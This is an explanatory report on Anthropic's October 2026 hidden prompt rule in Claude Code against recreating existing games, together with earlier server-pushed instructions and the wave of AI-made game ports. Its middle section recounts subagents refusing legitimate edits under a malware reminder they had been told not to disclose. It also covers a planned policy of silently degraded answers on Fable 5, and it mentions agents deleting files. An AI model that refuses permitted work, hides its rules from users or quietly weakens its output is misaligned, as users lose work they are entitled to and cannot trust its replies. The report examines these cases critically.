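# Anthropic's limits on copying existing video games with Claude Code, October and November 2026

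## Claude Code, its instructions and the kinds of game copying

Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, added two sentences to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling the model not to recreate a specific existing video game. Addy Osmani of Anthropic's technical staff confirmed the change on 30 October and, according to Blake (2026) in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games*, acknowledged that it had also blocked legitimate work. By 5 November, Anthropic had loosened the rule, and Claude now offers to build an original game in the requested genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

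### What Claude Code is

Claude Code is a program that lets a language model, Claude, do programming work on a user's own computer. With a chat assistant, the user has to copy any code from the reply into the project by hand. Claude Code gives the model tools to search and edit the project's files, run commands and look things up on the web. It runs in a terminal (the window for typed commands), a desktop app, code editors, a browser and Slack. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls Claude Code a "harness", meaning the layer of tools and text around the model, and the October rule was part of that layer.

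In late October the default model in Claude Code was Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists it as the default for subscribers from the Pro plan to the Enterprise plan, starting with version 2.1.280 of Claude Code. Before that version, Pro subscribers started on Sonnet 5, a model from a cheaper line. Users can switch models with one typed command, but anyone with an up-to-date copy who had not changed the setting was on Opus 5.5. Takahashi (2026), in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*, quotes Osmani as saying that the two sentences were in the prompt "on Opus 5.5", so the default strongly affected how many people the rule reached.

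Opus 5.5 is also good at the things game copying requires. One early tester used it to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Another tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest because of its graphics and polish. Anthropic picked both results for a launch announcement, so they show the model at its best.

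### The path of a request

When a user opens Claude Code in a platform game's folder and types "add a double jump", Claude Code adds much more text around those words before sending them to the model. The system prompt comes first. The operator, here Anthropic, places it before the user's messages, and the model treats it as standing instructions. Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md, where the user keeps the project's conventions, along with notes saved from earlier sessions (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes) and the current state of the project's version control. All this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which for Opus 5.5 is a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

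Claude Code assembles its system prompt from components, some included in every session and others only under certain conditions. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (2026), a blog post from April, mapped these components using Claude Code's source code, which had leaked by accident that spring. The part on tools, for instance, covers only the tools available in that session. Two people running the same version can therefore have different instructions, and a passage that appears only with Opus 5.5 is consistent with this.

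Claude Code sends the assembled text to the servers where the model runs. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool. For the double jump, it might request a search for the file that handles movement, then that file's contents, then an edit, then a test run. Claude Code carries out each step, adds the result to the context, and sends the enlarged context back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. A permission setting controls how much Claude Code can do unattended. In manual mode, it needs the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, an automatic check reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

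So a sentence in the system prompt applies to every round of the cycle, as well as to the opening request. The model's context also includes any project files it has read. If those files are full of another game's character names, the names can affect how the model applies a rule about existing games, even if the user only asked for a double jump.

### Training, instructions and classifiers

Anthropic can restrict what this cycle produces by training the model differently, adding an instruction to the prompt, or running a separate program, called a classifier, that checks requests and replies.

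Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so a limit that comes from training has no text that anybody could read or delete. Outsiders have to infer such a limit from the model's behaviour or from the tests its developer publishes, and the developer also has to rely on those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Opus 5.5, describes one of them. Anthropic tested the model as an agent, in Claude Code among other settings, with the extra safeguards of the public product switched off. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. These results show roughly how the model behaves when little besides training limits it.

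Leaving a subject out of training does little to limit a model's ability in it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had no specific training for cybersecurity tasks but still beat Opus 4.8 at them, probably because it was more capable in general. Programming a game also draws on general skill, so a developer probably could not train away the ability to copy games and keep the ability to make them. Further training could make the model less willing to help, but it also requires a new round of tests and usually a new model version, which makes it the slowest of the three methods.

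A written instruction is much quicker, because Anthropic can add a sentence to the system prompt and the model takes it into account from the next session on. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* gives an example from ordinary programming. The prompt for older models included the order "Never write multi-paragraph docstrings or multi-line comment blocks" (docstrings are notes that explain a piece of code). Anthropic knew the order was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but accepted that because the older models wrote too many incorrect comments without it. In the newer prompt, Anthropic asks for code that "reads like the surrounding code" and leaves the rest to the model's judgement. A flat prohibition is easy to apply but catches cases it shouldn't. Loosening it reduces those mistakes but makes the result depend more on how well the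 model judges. The same trade-off applies to a two-sentence rule about games.

Who can read such an instruction depends on the product. Anthropic publishes the text for its chat apps, and its *System prompts* lists the successive versions with the changes marked. At least in September 2025, Anthropic did not publish Claude Code's prompt, but parts of it were visible while the program ran, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). The visible parts were enough to compare two versions and count their lines, which fell from 188 before the update to 169 after.

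Piebald (2026), a software team outside Anthropic, keeps a public list of Claude Code's prompts and updates it within minutes of each release. The list had 515 prompts by June 2026, and its changelog covered 216 versions by late that month. Claude Code 2.0 had come out in September 2025, so Anthropic had been releasing about five versions a week, any of which could contain new instructions.

Anthropic can also change the prompt without releasing a new version, by using a server-side flag, a named setting that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers. The October rule arrived this way, according to a post by a YouTuber called Chasm, reproduced in Parreno's *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (2026). Someone who checks each new version for changes can miss text added this way, at least until it appears in a running session. Anthropic warns users in general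 terms that if Claude follows a rule they did not write, the rule may come from text that Claude Code has added. Its documentation explains how to remove some of these additions, such as the credit line Claude puts on saved changes, but Chasm found no setting to remove the rule on games.

Only the model enforces a written instruction. It has to identify which requests the instruction covers, and may refuse a permitted request or carry out a prohibited one. A refusal looks like any other reply, so the user may not be able to tell whether it came from the instruction, from training or from a misreading of the request.

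A classifier does not depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes automated checks that run on every user request to Opus 5.5 and also cover everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved notes. They look for four things:

| What the classifier looks for | What happens to a request it flags on Opus 5.5 |
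| - | - |
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Certain work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

Copyright and games are not on the list. The October rule was an instruction in the prompt, separate from the filters that stopped some reverse-engineering work on Opus 5.5 at about the same time.

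How these classifiers work is not public, but the user can see when one has acted. A notice appears, the reply is labelled with the model that wrote it, and the session stays on the older model until the user switches back. The cause can be harder to find, because a session's first request already includes the CLAUDE.md file and the version-control status. Security material in a project can therefore trigger the classifier before the user has typed anything unusual. Anthropic suggests starting Claude Code in a "safe mode" that leaves out the user's customisations, to see whether the flag goes away.

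Anthropic can retune a classifier without retraining the model behind it, and plans to. It launched Opus 5.5 with what it calls a "temporarily wider safety margin" in its cyber safeguards while it worked on reducing false positives, meaning blocks on work the safeguards were not meant to stop. It gave no end date for the wider margin. Retuning is probably slower than editing a sentence in the instructions, since the company has to check that a narrower filter still catches real attacks.

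### Kinds of game copying

Reports on the episode use terms for game copying loosely. In *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games*, Bhutia calls a group of projects "clones", though they are mostly mods and ports. The kinds of copying differ in what the maker takes from the original, and a rule against recreating a game fits some of them better than others.

A clone is a new program that reproduces the play, look or content of a particular existing game. *Mino*, an iPhone game from 2009, had the same falling pieces, board and rules as *Tetris*, but its code was newly written. The maker of a clone can work entirely from playing the game or watching somebody else play it, without using any of the original program's code.

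A genre game shares the conventions of a type of game without copying a particular title. In *Bejeweled* (2001) the player swaps neighbouring gems to line up three of a kind. *Candy Crush Saga* (2012) uses the same basic move with its own art, levels and obstacles, and both belong to the genre called match-3. An ordinary request can produce either a genre game or a clone. Takahashi gives the example of asking Claude Code for a "match-3 game like Candy Crush", which it can build quickly. Whether the result is a clone depends on how much of *Candy Crush* ends up in it.

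A mod is a change that a player or another outsider makes to an existing game, and it usually needs a copy of the original to run. Bhutia mentions one that puts Nintendo's Mario into *Elden Ring*, a fantasy game from a different company. That mod uses material from two owners, although it leaves most of *Elden Ring* unchanged.

A port is a version of an existing game made to run on a system the original was not released for. Bhutia's examples include *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, which now runs in a web browser. Anthropic has itself promoted a port made with Claude Code. Its recorded conference talk *Era Online* (2026) describes how one person used Claude to bring back a 1999 online role-playing game written in Visual Basic 6, a long-obsolete programming language. The model first explored the old game and built its own tools for the job, then moved the game to modern software.

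Porting is easiest with the source code, the text that programmers write. Players normally get only the finished program, which is produced by a compiler, a tool that translates source code into instructions for one kind of processor and discards most of the names and comments. Decompilation reconstructs readable source code from the finished program. Fans did this for *Super Mario 64*, a 1996 Nintendo game, and published the result in 2019. They could check their work by compiling the new source and comparing the output with the original, byte for byte. Decompilation is one method of reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions by examining it.

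In recompilation, as game fans use the word, a tool translates the finished program's processor instructions into a form that a modern compiler accepts, without first turning them into readable code. The compiler then builds a program for the new machine. PlayGround.ru's *Claude Code ограничил воссоздание существующих игр*, a Russian report on the October rule, links to news of one such project, which brought the console version of *007: Nightfire* to the PC with mouse control and support for very wide screens. Decompilation produces code that people can study and change, while recompilation produces a game that runs. Some projects combine the two, and Bhutia treats them as halves of one process.

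Osmani also said in the statement that the rule was not meant to restrict games built from the user's own designs and assets (the art, sound, music and other material that goes into a game). *Stardew Valley* (2016), for which Eric Barone did all the programming, art and music, is a well-known example of such a game. It is also a genre game that clearly draws on the farming series *Harvest Moon*.

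As that example shows, the categories overlap, and most of them don't indicate whether the copier has permission. A studio that moves its own twenty-year-old game to a new console is porting a specific existing game from its own designs and assets.

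## Earlier hidden instructions and silent limits in Claude, April to June 2026

The flag that delivered the October rule, `tengu_heron_brook`, was about five months old by then. Parreno links to *Tell HN*, a thread about it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The poster, matheusmoreira (2026), had found the flag that day after upgrading to version 2.1.150 of Claude Code. Anthropic released that version on 23 May 2026, according to *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.149 to v2.1.150* (Ishikawa, 2026), so the thread dates from late May.

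### How text arrives from Anthropic's servers

matheusmoreira edits Claude Code's built-in prompts and asks Claude to search each new version for passages worth changing. In 2.1.150, the search turned up a slot in the system prompt for text that is not in the program at all. Claude Code fills the slot as follows:

1. When it starts, Claude Code requests data from Anthropic's servers and saves the reply on the user's disk.
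2. While it runs, it refreshes the value of `tengu_heron_brook` every 60 seconds through GrowthBook, a service for switching software features on and off remotely.
3. If either source returns text, Claude Code adds it to the system prompt as a separate section, next to the built-in instructions on how the model should behave.

Earlier versions had a similar slot, but it was always empty. matheusmoreira published the commands for finding the code in the downloaded program so others could check. Anthropic's reply on Claude Code's public issue tracker also broadly confirms the finding. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* (2026), an essay on the risks for businesses, reports that a maintainer replied to issue 62061, saying that the team sometimes runs experiments on the system prompt to evaluate quality and avoid breaking things that used to work.

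Such a channel is sensible because it lets Anthropic try out a sentence before building it into a release, and withdraw it quickly if it does harm. But experiments can also make faults harder to trace, even inside the company. In a report on a bug that had made Claude forgetful, Anthropic wrote that two unrelated experiments, one of them a server-side experiment that ran only internally, had at first made the bug difficult to reproduce. Customers who don't know which experiments are running have even less information for tracing a fault.

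The release notes for 2.1.150 listed only "Internal infrastructure improvements (no user-facing changes)". To read the added text, a user has to find the saved copy on disk or record what Claude Code sends to the model. Claude Code can log its full requests, but *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* says this logging is off by default. Turning it on also stores the whole conversation, which may include private source code.

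matheusmoreira found the channel alarming because the model that receives the text can run commands on the user's computer. The essay is calmer on this point. Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, so a new sentence in the prompt cannot give the model access that the user has withheld. But the permission rules only limit what the model may do. They offer no protection against an instruction to refuse work, which was the effect of the October rule.

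### Turning the channel off

Chasm's post claimed that the October rule had "no setting to turn it off". There seems to have been no setting for that rule alone, but users could already block the whole channel. In May, the maintainer had named two environment variables (values that a user sets for a program to read) as ways to opt out of the experiments. One was `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which matheusmoreira had checked and found to block the added text. The other was `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`. The October rule came through the same flag, so these settings would probably have blocked it too.

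A developer who used them to remove two sentences about games also stopped Claude Code from fetching any of its flags. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists thirteen functions that stop working or change as a result. For example, users on the Pro, Max and Team plans can no longer start in auto mode by default, and nobody can use Remote Control or the import command.

Claude Code normally doesn't fetch the flag when it reaches the model through another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. If the rule was delivered only through the flag, most people using Claude Code through those services probably never received it.

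On 6 November, Anthropic (2026) added a more direct switch, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. It stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so every flag has its built-in default value, but Claude Code still sends telemetry (usage data) to Anthropic. The changelog does not connect the switch with the complaints about games.

### The malware reminder

In April, a different piece of added text had already stopped some legitimate work. Whenever the model read a file, Claude Code attached a reminder to the file's contents, telling the model to check for malware and to refuse to "improve or augment the code". Anthropic presumably meant the model to refuse only when the code was malware, but the sentence about refusing left out that condition.

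Some subagents took it as a ban on editing anything. A subagent is another instance of the model that the main agent starts to handle part of a job. rentierdigital.xyz's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* describes issue 49363, in which a developer ran five subagents in parallel on one set of code changes, all with the same model, harness and prompt. Two finished the work, while the other three read some files and then refused to edit them. When the main agent asked why, one replied, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules."

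The developer had not written the reminder and had no easy way to learn of it. According to rentierdigital.xyz, the reminder also contained an instruction never to mention it to the user, so the model could cite "system rules" in a refusal without revealing what they were. In issue 53207, another developer got the model to explain that it had read the text as two separate rules, one to check whether the file was malware and one not to modify any code.

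The blog attributes the refusals to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April with the promise that it would follow instructions more literally. According to the blog, older models had supplied the missing condition themselves, and Opus 4.7 did not. The author acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed this. A more literal model may well have made the refusals more common, but it can't fully explain them, because two of the five subagents read the same text and kept working.

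The fault also seems to be older than Opus 4.7. The blog cites an earlier report, issue 47027, which it says was fixed in version 2.1.92 in February. That date must be wrong, because The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the release of version 2.1.91 to 2 April. The refusals in issue 49363 happened in version 2.1.111, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company had reached 2.1.113 by 17 April. The refusals were therefore back about two weeks after the reported fix.

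They also affected Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness and customers cannot replace it. In *Regression*, another Hacker News thread, a customer describes agents that used time and tokens checking each file, concluded that it was not malware, and then quit anyway because they took the reminder as a ban on writing code. Anthropic charged for all of these sessions. The customer believed that an earlier Hacker News discussion had prompted the first fix and hoped this post would prompt a second.

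The reminder used up tokens even when the model understood it correctly. rentierdigital.xyz reports that one developer counted 10,040 reminders in 32 days of traffic, none of them attached to malware. The blog estimates that the reminders wasted 5.3 million tokens per user per month, or about $133. That is more than 500 tokens per reminder, although the blog says the text is under fifty words long. The estimate is probably much too high, unless it includes the times Claude Code resent the same reminder in later rounds of a session.

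Several people in *Regression* objected to the design as well as the wording. One doubted that a model could check every file carefully enough to matter without at least doubling the processing. Another compared the reminder to an insurance policy for Anthropic that its users paid for. A third suggested running the check separately and removing it from the context whenever it found nothing, so it could not affect the rest of the job.

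Anthropic was guarding against a real risk, since a programming agent that improves any code it is given will also improve malware. A better sentence could have covered that risk with fewer refusals. The wording proposed in the blog puts the condition first and adds what to do otherwise, so that the model refuses if the file appears to be malware and proceeds normally if not. OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, had a short ban with a built-in exception. Its instructions for GPT-5.5, which Willison (2026) quoted in April, told the model not to talk about goblins and various other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

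A condition helps only if the model can detect whether it is met. Malware often contains recognizable code, such as a routine that collects passwords, but the blog's author has no good answer for rules that depend on the user's intentions. A rule on copying games is similarly difficult to apply, because a game's code doesn't show whether the person working on it owns the original.

### Silent limits on Fable 5

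The subagents stopped openly, so the developer could tell that something was wrong. In June, Anthropic announced a limit that would have given the user no sign of it. It appeared in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage a day later in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

The limit applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable ones. The system card's examples were pretraining pipelines (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialised chip design. Anthropic kept its safeguards visible for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train other models on Claude's output. For requests about frontier development, Fable 5 would still answer,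 but less effectively.

Anthropic named three possible methods. It could modify the prompt, the text that the model receives. It could apply steering vectors, sets of numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, extra training that adjusts only a small part of a model. All three can leave a reply looking normal, so the user might blame a poor answer on a hard problem or an ordinary mistake.

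Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. According to the system card, a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted the limit to be silent. A likely reason is that a visible block would show a rival which requests to reword.

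Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could be far higher. The estimate also doesn't separate rivals' requests from those of, for example, a university group designing chips for research. Such a group could report a false positive if the block were visible, but might never notice a silent one.

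Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He also thought the talk of self-improving AI sounded like science fiction. The second complaint is weaker. People who take the danger seriously can still object to paying for answers that the supplier has secretly made worse, especially since openly refusing would also withhold the help.

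Many researchers were angry too, and Anthropic reversed the policy, as Willison noted in an update. There was little time to observe any effect before the model went offline. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice written for Claude and reproduced in Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Anthropic has kept a limit on the subject but made it visible, as one of the classifiers on Opus 5.5.

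### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic had announced the Fable 5 policy, although customers would not have known when it applied. It did not announce a marker that Claude Code had been hiding in its system prompt since version 2.1.91 in April. The marker worked only when a user sent requests through an address other than Anthropic's, as some companies and resellers do. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* explains the code, which an outside researcher had extracted from the program. In the line with the date, Claude Code replaced the hyphens with slashes if the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. It also replaced the apostrophe with one of three lookalikes if the address matched a list of 147 internet domains and 11 keywords associated with AI companies.

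The marker was meant to give Anthropic information about the user and contained no instructions for how the model should behave. According to Malwarebytes, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment, launched in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output. Those are ordinary commercial aims, but the marker could also be applied to a company that routed its traffic through its own gateway for security. Anthropic removed it after users made it public.

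Anthropic has been more open about its chat products, whose published prompts go back to July 2024. In April, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company to publish such prompts. Customers learned about the reminder, the flag and the marker in Claude Code from other users who took the program apart or recorded its traffic.

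## AI-made game ports, mash-ups and clones up to October 2026

Anthropic added the October rule five weeks after it released Opus 5.5. In that time, hobbyists used AI to take apart well-known games and get them running in web browsers, and rights holders sent hundreds of takedown notices. Small studios also began to worry that strangers would copy their games before release.

The wave began before Opus 5.5. In August, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) described playable AI-made games, including a snowboarding game, one in the style of Nintendo's *Animal Crossing*, and a Spider-Man demo. According to Axios, the models of that time could only remake existing games, because they relied on material such as YouTube clips of old games to build levels and maps, and anything that looked original took a lot of expensive prompting. "Only" is probably too strong, but if original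 games cost more to make, people who wanted a playable game for little money had a reason to copy.

### How people decompiled games by hand

The fans who decompiled *Super Mario 64* followed the hobby's strictest standard, matching decompilation, which requires the new source code to compile to exactly the original program. *decomp dev*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, describes such projects as writing everything from scratch, usually in C or C++.

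Volunteers go through the game one function at a time. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as reducing the player's health after a hit. A tool called a disassembler lists the function's processor instructions. The volunteer writes C code that should do the same job, compiles it and compares the resulting instructions with the list. If a single instruction differs, the volunteer changes the code and tries again. The instructions usually match only if the volunteer uses the same compiler as the original studio, which for an old console game may date from the 1990s.

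Code that behaves correctly can still fail to match. If a volunteer declares two variables in a different order from the original programmer, the compiler may store them in different places, and the instructions will differ even though the game would play identically. So people can spend days trying to match a function they already understand. But once the code matches, nobody has to play the game for weeks to find out whether it contains mistakes.

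A large game has thousands of functions, most of them stripped of their names. Luke Street, a programmer known online as "encounter", ran decomp.dev, a site that tracked decompilation projects. In a statement quoted in Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), Street estimated that decompiling any moderately sized game takes years, even with several active contributors.

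A finished decompilation gives the volunteers source code for the original console. To make a port, someone still has to replace the code that handles that console's graphics, sound and controllers. According to *decomp dev*, fewer than half of finished decompilations lead to a PC port, although many people use the two terms interchangeably.

### What coding agents changed

Matching decompilation suits a coding agent because a program can check every attempt. Claude Code can write a function, run the compiler, read the differences from the original code and try again, as it does in other programming jobs. It can make dozens of attempts at one function, and several agents can work on different functions at once. Hobbyists have also connected Claude Code to the debugger of a console emulator (a program that imitates the console), which lets the agent pause a game and read its memory to find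 out what a piece of data is for.

Street wrote that recent models had become much better at following complicated directions and at finding leftover names and debugging information in other material, and that they could write "natural code with enough guidance". The guidance matters because the automatic check covers only the instructions the compiler produces. An agent can produce a perfect match from source code full of meaningless names and odd constructions, but that code would be of little use to anyone who wants to learn how the game works.

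Exact hours and costs for these projects are scarce, but the dates of two projects in Gach's *Activision And Bethesda Crackdown On GenAI MW2 And Fallout Projects* (2026) give some idea of the speed. On 28 September, ChrisFirst posted a clip of *Fallout: New York*, a browser game made with Opus 5.5. The model had been out for six days, so the work took no longer than that, unless ChrisFirst had early access or began with another model. The game had quests, branching dialogue, and the aiming system and wrist computer from the *Fallout* series. The program generated every building, weapon, face and sound without using picture or sound files. But ChrisFirst had not decompiled anything, and the clip doesn't show how much there was to play.

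Two days later, Maurice Heumann wrote that a decompilation of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* was nearly finished, with 17 agents working in parallel. He said the game was "fully playable" with only a few visible bugs. His post gives no starting date, so it's unclear how long the work took, and a playable decompilation meets a lower standard than a matching one. That weekend he also complained that the agents had deleted files again.

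Simple games take less time to copy. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* says a low-quality imitation takes "just a few hours" of work.

Reporters emphasize different models. In *Vibe-Coded Browser Ports Of Games Work Perfectly, Unfortunately* (2026), Parker attributes the sudden flood to Opus 5.5, which Parker calls extremely good at decompiling. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write a program while paying little attention to the code.) Koebler cites GPT-6 Astra, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as an example of a model that makes decompilation trivially easy. Both accounts can be true, but if a rival's model could do the same work, a rule in Claude Code could stop only some of the copying.

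### The end of decomp.dev's public index

On 15 October, Street announced the closure of decomp.dev's public index. The site had shown how far volunteers had got in decompiling dozens of classic games. According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, a percentage meter rose towards 100 as they matched each function. Volunteers had to connect their projects to the site for them to appear there, and some chose not to because they didn't want the attention.

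Street closed only part of the site, although several headlines said it was shutting down. Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026) explains that the site took its public list of projects offline and stopped accepting new projects. Existing projects kept their individual pages, the site continued to track them, and the historical data remained available.

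Street wrote that AI could speed up the work considerably with proper guidance and review, but objected to how people were using it. The projects publish their code so that others can contribute, and anyone can make a fork, a separate copy to develop independently. Some people were forking unfinished projects and completing them with AI, even where the original team avoided AI for legal or ethical reasons. Street called these "hostile forks" because they gave almost nothing back. Other teams accepted AI but didn't want unchecked contributions.

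People also raced to release ports. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Street's view that porting is relatively easy compared with decompilation, especially with existing tools. While volunteers were still decompiling a game, somebody else could take their work and release a "half-baked, barely-functional port". Anyone with an AI subscription could also make a basic port by recompilation, without producing readable code. Such a port may run, but its maker may not understand it well enough to add anything.

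The percentage meter made this worse. When people did the matching, a rising number showed that somebody had put in effort and probably learned something about the game. Agents could raise the number without anyone doing either. Street wrote that the meter had become a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to burn tokens. Nobody could tell anymore which projects people were leading, and one hobbyist could not enforce standards across hundreds of projects.

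No one named in the coverage argued for keeping the index open, and the disagreement was about AI itself. According to VGC, the community was divided between people who welcomed the speed and people who thought AI was harming the hobby, and some hobbyists consider decompilation one of the best uses for a language model. They could reply to Street that open source allows people to finish stalled projects. DarioSamo, who led a fan-made PC port of *Banjo-Kazooie*, sided with Street. After the release of an AI-assisted port of the sequel, *Banjo-Tooie*, DarioSamo called such ports "a race to the bottom" and made clear that the *Banjo-Tooie* port was someone else's work.

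### Browser versions and mash-ups

By 9 October, people were sharing lists of large commercial games that ran in a browser tab. Parker tried several, including *Halo: Combat Evolved*, *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, *Skate 3* and *The Simpsons: Hit and Run*, and found some nearly flawless. *Halo* had at least four browser versions, one with working online servers. *The Simpsons* could target 240 frames per second, far more than Parker remembered from childhood.

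Most of these games date from the PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3. Parker points out that the PlayStation 3 had about 512 megabytes of memory, while the browser Parker was writing in was using about 1,200. Ordinary computers had therefore been powerful enough for years, but nobody had been willing to do the work.

According to VGC, fan decompilations leave out the game's art and sound, and players have to supply their own copy. But a post promoting the browser versions advertised that "Your PC does not need the game installed!" The host of such a game has to provide the original art, sound and levels as well as the code, unless the maker has created replacements.

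It isn't always clear whether a browser version is a port or a clone. In *Activision fait retirer des versions IA de Call of Duty* (2026), Loupia describes two *Black Ops* projects by a developer called Luckey Faraday as recreations, while Faraday spoke of having ported the games. One, titled *Claude of Duty: Vibe Slops II*, offered matches against six computer-controlled opponents on two maps from *Black Ops II*. Both were free amateur projects.

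ArkWeb is a mash-up by luki-1, who published it on GitHub in early October. It lets the player swing through the Gotham City of *Batman: Arkham Knight* as Spider-Man. *Batman jest już zbędny. Spider-Man nowym obrońcą Gotham* (Petryszyn, 2026) describes it as a way of joining that game to *Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered*, which comes from a different studio. According to PlayGround.ru's *Энтузиаст перенес Человека-паука с оригинальной физикой полетов в Batman*, the project is experimental and keeps the Spider-Man game's web-swinging physics. Bhutia opens an article on Anthropic's rule with ArkWeb and says that many makers of such projects used Claude. That doesn't establish that luki-1 did, and the evidence that ArkWeb involved AI at all is weak.

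The evidence is better for a PC port of *Bloodborne*, a game Sony had released only for PlayStation. The port added multiplayer and keyboard and mouse support. Its credits said Claude had a part in almost every aspect of the work, according to GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games*.

Many rights holders responded with notices under the DMCA, a US copyright law that gives websites a reason to remove material quickly when its owner complains. Parker's *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft* (2026) counts hundreds of such notices in about four weeks. The table shows what is known about the projects in the news.

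| Project | AI tool | Rights holder's response | Reported by |
| - | - | - | - |
| *Fallout: New York* | Claude Opus 5.5 | ChrisFirst gave up on 1 October after an apparent legal threat from Bethesda | Gach |
| *Modern Warfare 2* decompilation | 17 agents, model not known | Activision had Heumann's video removed, and the site said to host the code went offline | Gach |
| Two *Black Ops* browser games | AI agents; one title suggests Claude | Activision had both removed | Loupia |
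| *Fortnite* in a browser | Not known | Epic Games sent a notice on 10 October | Parker |
| Browser games related to *Minecraft*, *Call of Duty* and *Halo* | Not known | Microsoft sent several notices | Parker |
| *Vice City*, *Skate 3* and *The Simpsons* in a browser | Probably Claude Opus 5.5 | None known | Parker |
| *Bloodborne* on PC | Claude | None known | GamesRadar+ |
| ArkWeb | Not known | None known | Petryszyn |

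Microsoft owns both Activision and Bethesda, so all the known action in the table except Epic's notice came from one group of companies. GitHub's public log of notices for October also includes complaints from smaller studios about published source code for *Slay the Spire 2*, *Celeste* and *RimWorld*. Parker says independent games are the main targets of the flood, and stresses that these three contain no AI-generated material.

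Parker has less sympathy for Microsoft and Epic, which promote AI in their own products but object when other people use it on their games. The charge of hypocrisy is understandable, but it is a poor argument for copying, because a company can use AI to write its own software and still object when somebody gives away *Minecraft*.

A takedown notice removes one copy but doesn't stop someone else from making another, which had become quick and easy. Gach questioned how long publishers could keep up, and noted that, unlike some film studios, they had not yet sued any AI company. A restriction inside the tool applies before there is a copy to take down. The October rule covered only games, though Koebler also reports mostly functional AI-made versions of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office from the same few days.

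### Clones of small studios' games

Fans usually gave their ports away, while commercial cloners want to sell a copy or release it before the original. Such companies were in business long before AI could write code. Michet, in *I recommend this article about game cloning*, notes that they had operated around the world for years. Some seem to have used ready-made templates for Unity, a common game engine, and just changed the graphics.

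Koebler reports that small developers regularly complain of "clean room" AI clones, whose makers never look at the original code. A short video may give them enough to work from. In mid-March, the developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a prototype version of *Tetris* in which the whole board rotates, and hundreds of people replied that they wanted to play it. Holmér told 404 Media that anyone watching could "understand the full extent of it". That clarity helped the clip attract players, but it would have helped someone copying the game just as much.

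Many of these worries centred on Steam, Valve's PC game store. At least eight games with similar names followed Studio Bitdot's *Needle In A Haystack Simulator*, according to Output Lag's *Valve won’t ban AI-made games* (2026). Some studios began labelling their games "ORIGINAL". Similar names don't prove that anyone used AI, since fashionable ideas have always attracted imitators.

On 20 October, YNOT, a team of two developers in South Korea, took down the free Steam demo of their Halloween cooking game *Spookitchen*, three days after they heard that somebody was copying it with AI. They did so in the middle of Next Fest, a Steam event at which studios show demos of coming games. The team called the removal "only a temporary measure, not a fundamental solution". It lost them part of the event's publicity, and a cloner could still use what they had already seen.

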